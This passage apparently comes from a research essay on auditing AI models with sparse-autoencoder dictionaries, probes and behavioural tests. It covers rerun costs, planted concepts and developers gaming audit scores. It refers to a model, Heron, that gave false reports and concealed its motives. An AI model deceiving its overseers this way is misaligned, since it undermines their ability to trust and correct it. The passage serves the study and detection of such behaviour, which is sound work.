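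The objection is stronger for time. A month of training could delay a release, and the training time multiplies if the auditor wants several layers. A developer could do fewer reruns, but a result that reappeared in all five of five reruns would support a reappearance rate of only 55%. Liu and Han suggest using ICA, which takes little compute, as a first look to decide where dictionaries are worth training. That could at least reduce the number of layers that need them.

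### Would probes and behavioural tests be enough?

For Heron's false reports, a linear probe might well have been enough to detect concealment, since the auditor had labelled examples. Probes take much less compute than SAEs and did better at detecting harmful requests. Training a standard probe on the same data gives the same result every time, so the 20 reruns would be unnecessary. The auditor would still need new conversations, a random-weight control and an intervention. A dictionary is more useful for the shopping conversations, where the motive for a bad recommendation could have been something other than concealment.

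Behavioural tests can also fail to distinguish models that work differently inside. He and colleagues built two small networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs at a set delay but use different internal mechanisms. No number of input–output tests at that delay can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Such differences matter to auditors because they can't test every input, and a model's mechanism may affect its behaviour on the inputs they never try. If they could test every input and found no difference in behaviour, the internal difference would be harmless.

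### Will developers optimize for the score?

Some scores are easy to improve without making the features more meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues made features more stable by changing the training loss to give more weight to directions with little variance, but reconstruction became much worse. Mahale cites earlier work in which two common scores for explanations rose even though neither the explanations nor the model's predictions had changed.

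Reporting several measures together makes this harder, because a developer who gains stability this way must also report the loss in reconstruction. The planted concepts offer more protection if the auditor chooses them after the developer has fixed the training method, keeps them secret and replaces them for the next audit. A developer could then raise the detection rate only by finding more kinds of planted concept. The developer might still get better at finding planted directions but not at finding what the model has learned, so the auditor would occasionally need to plant behaviours through training instead.
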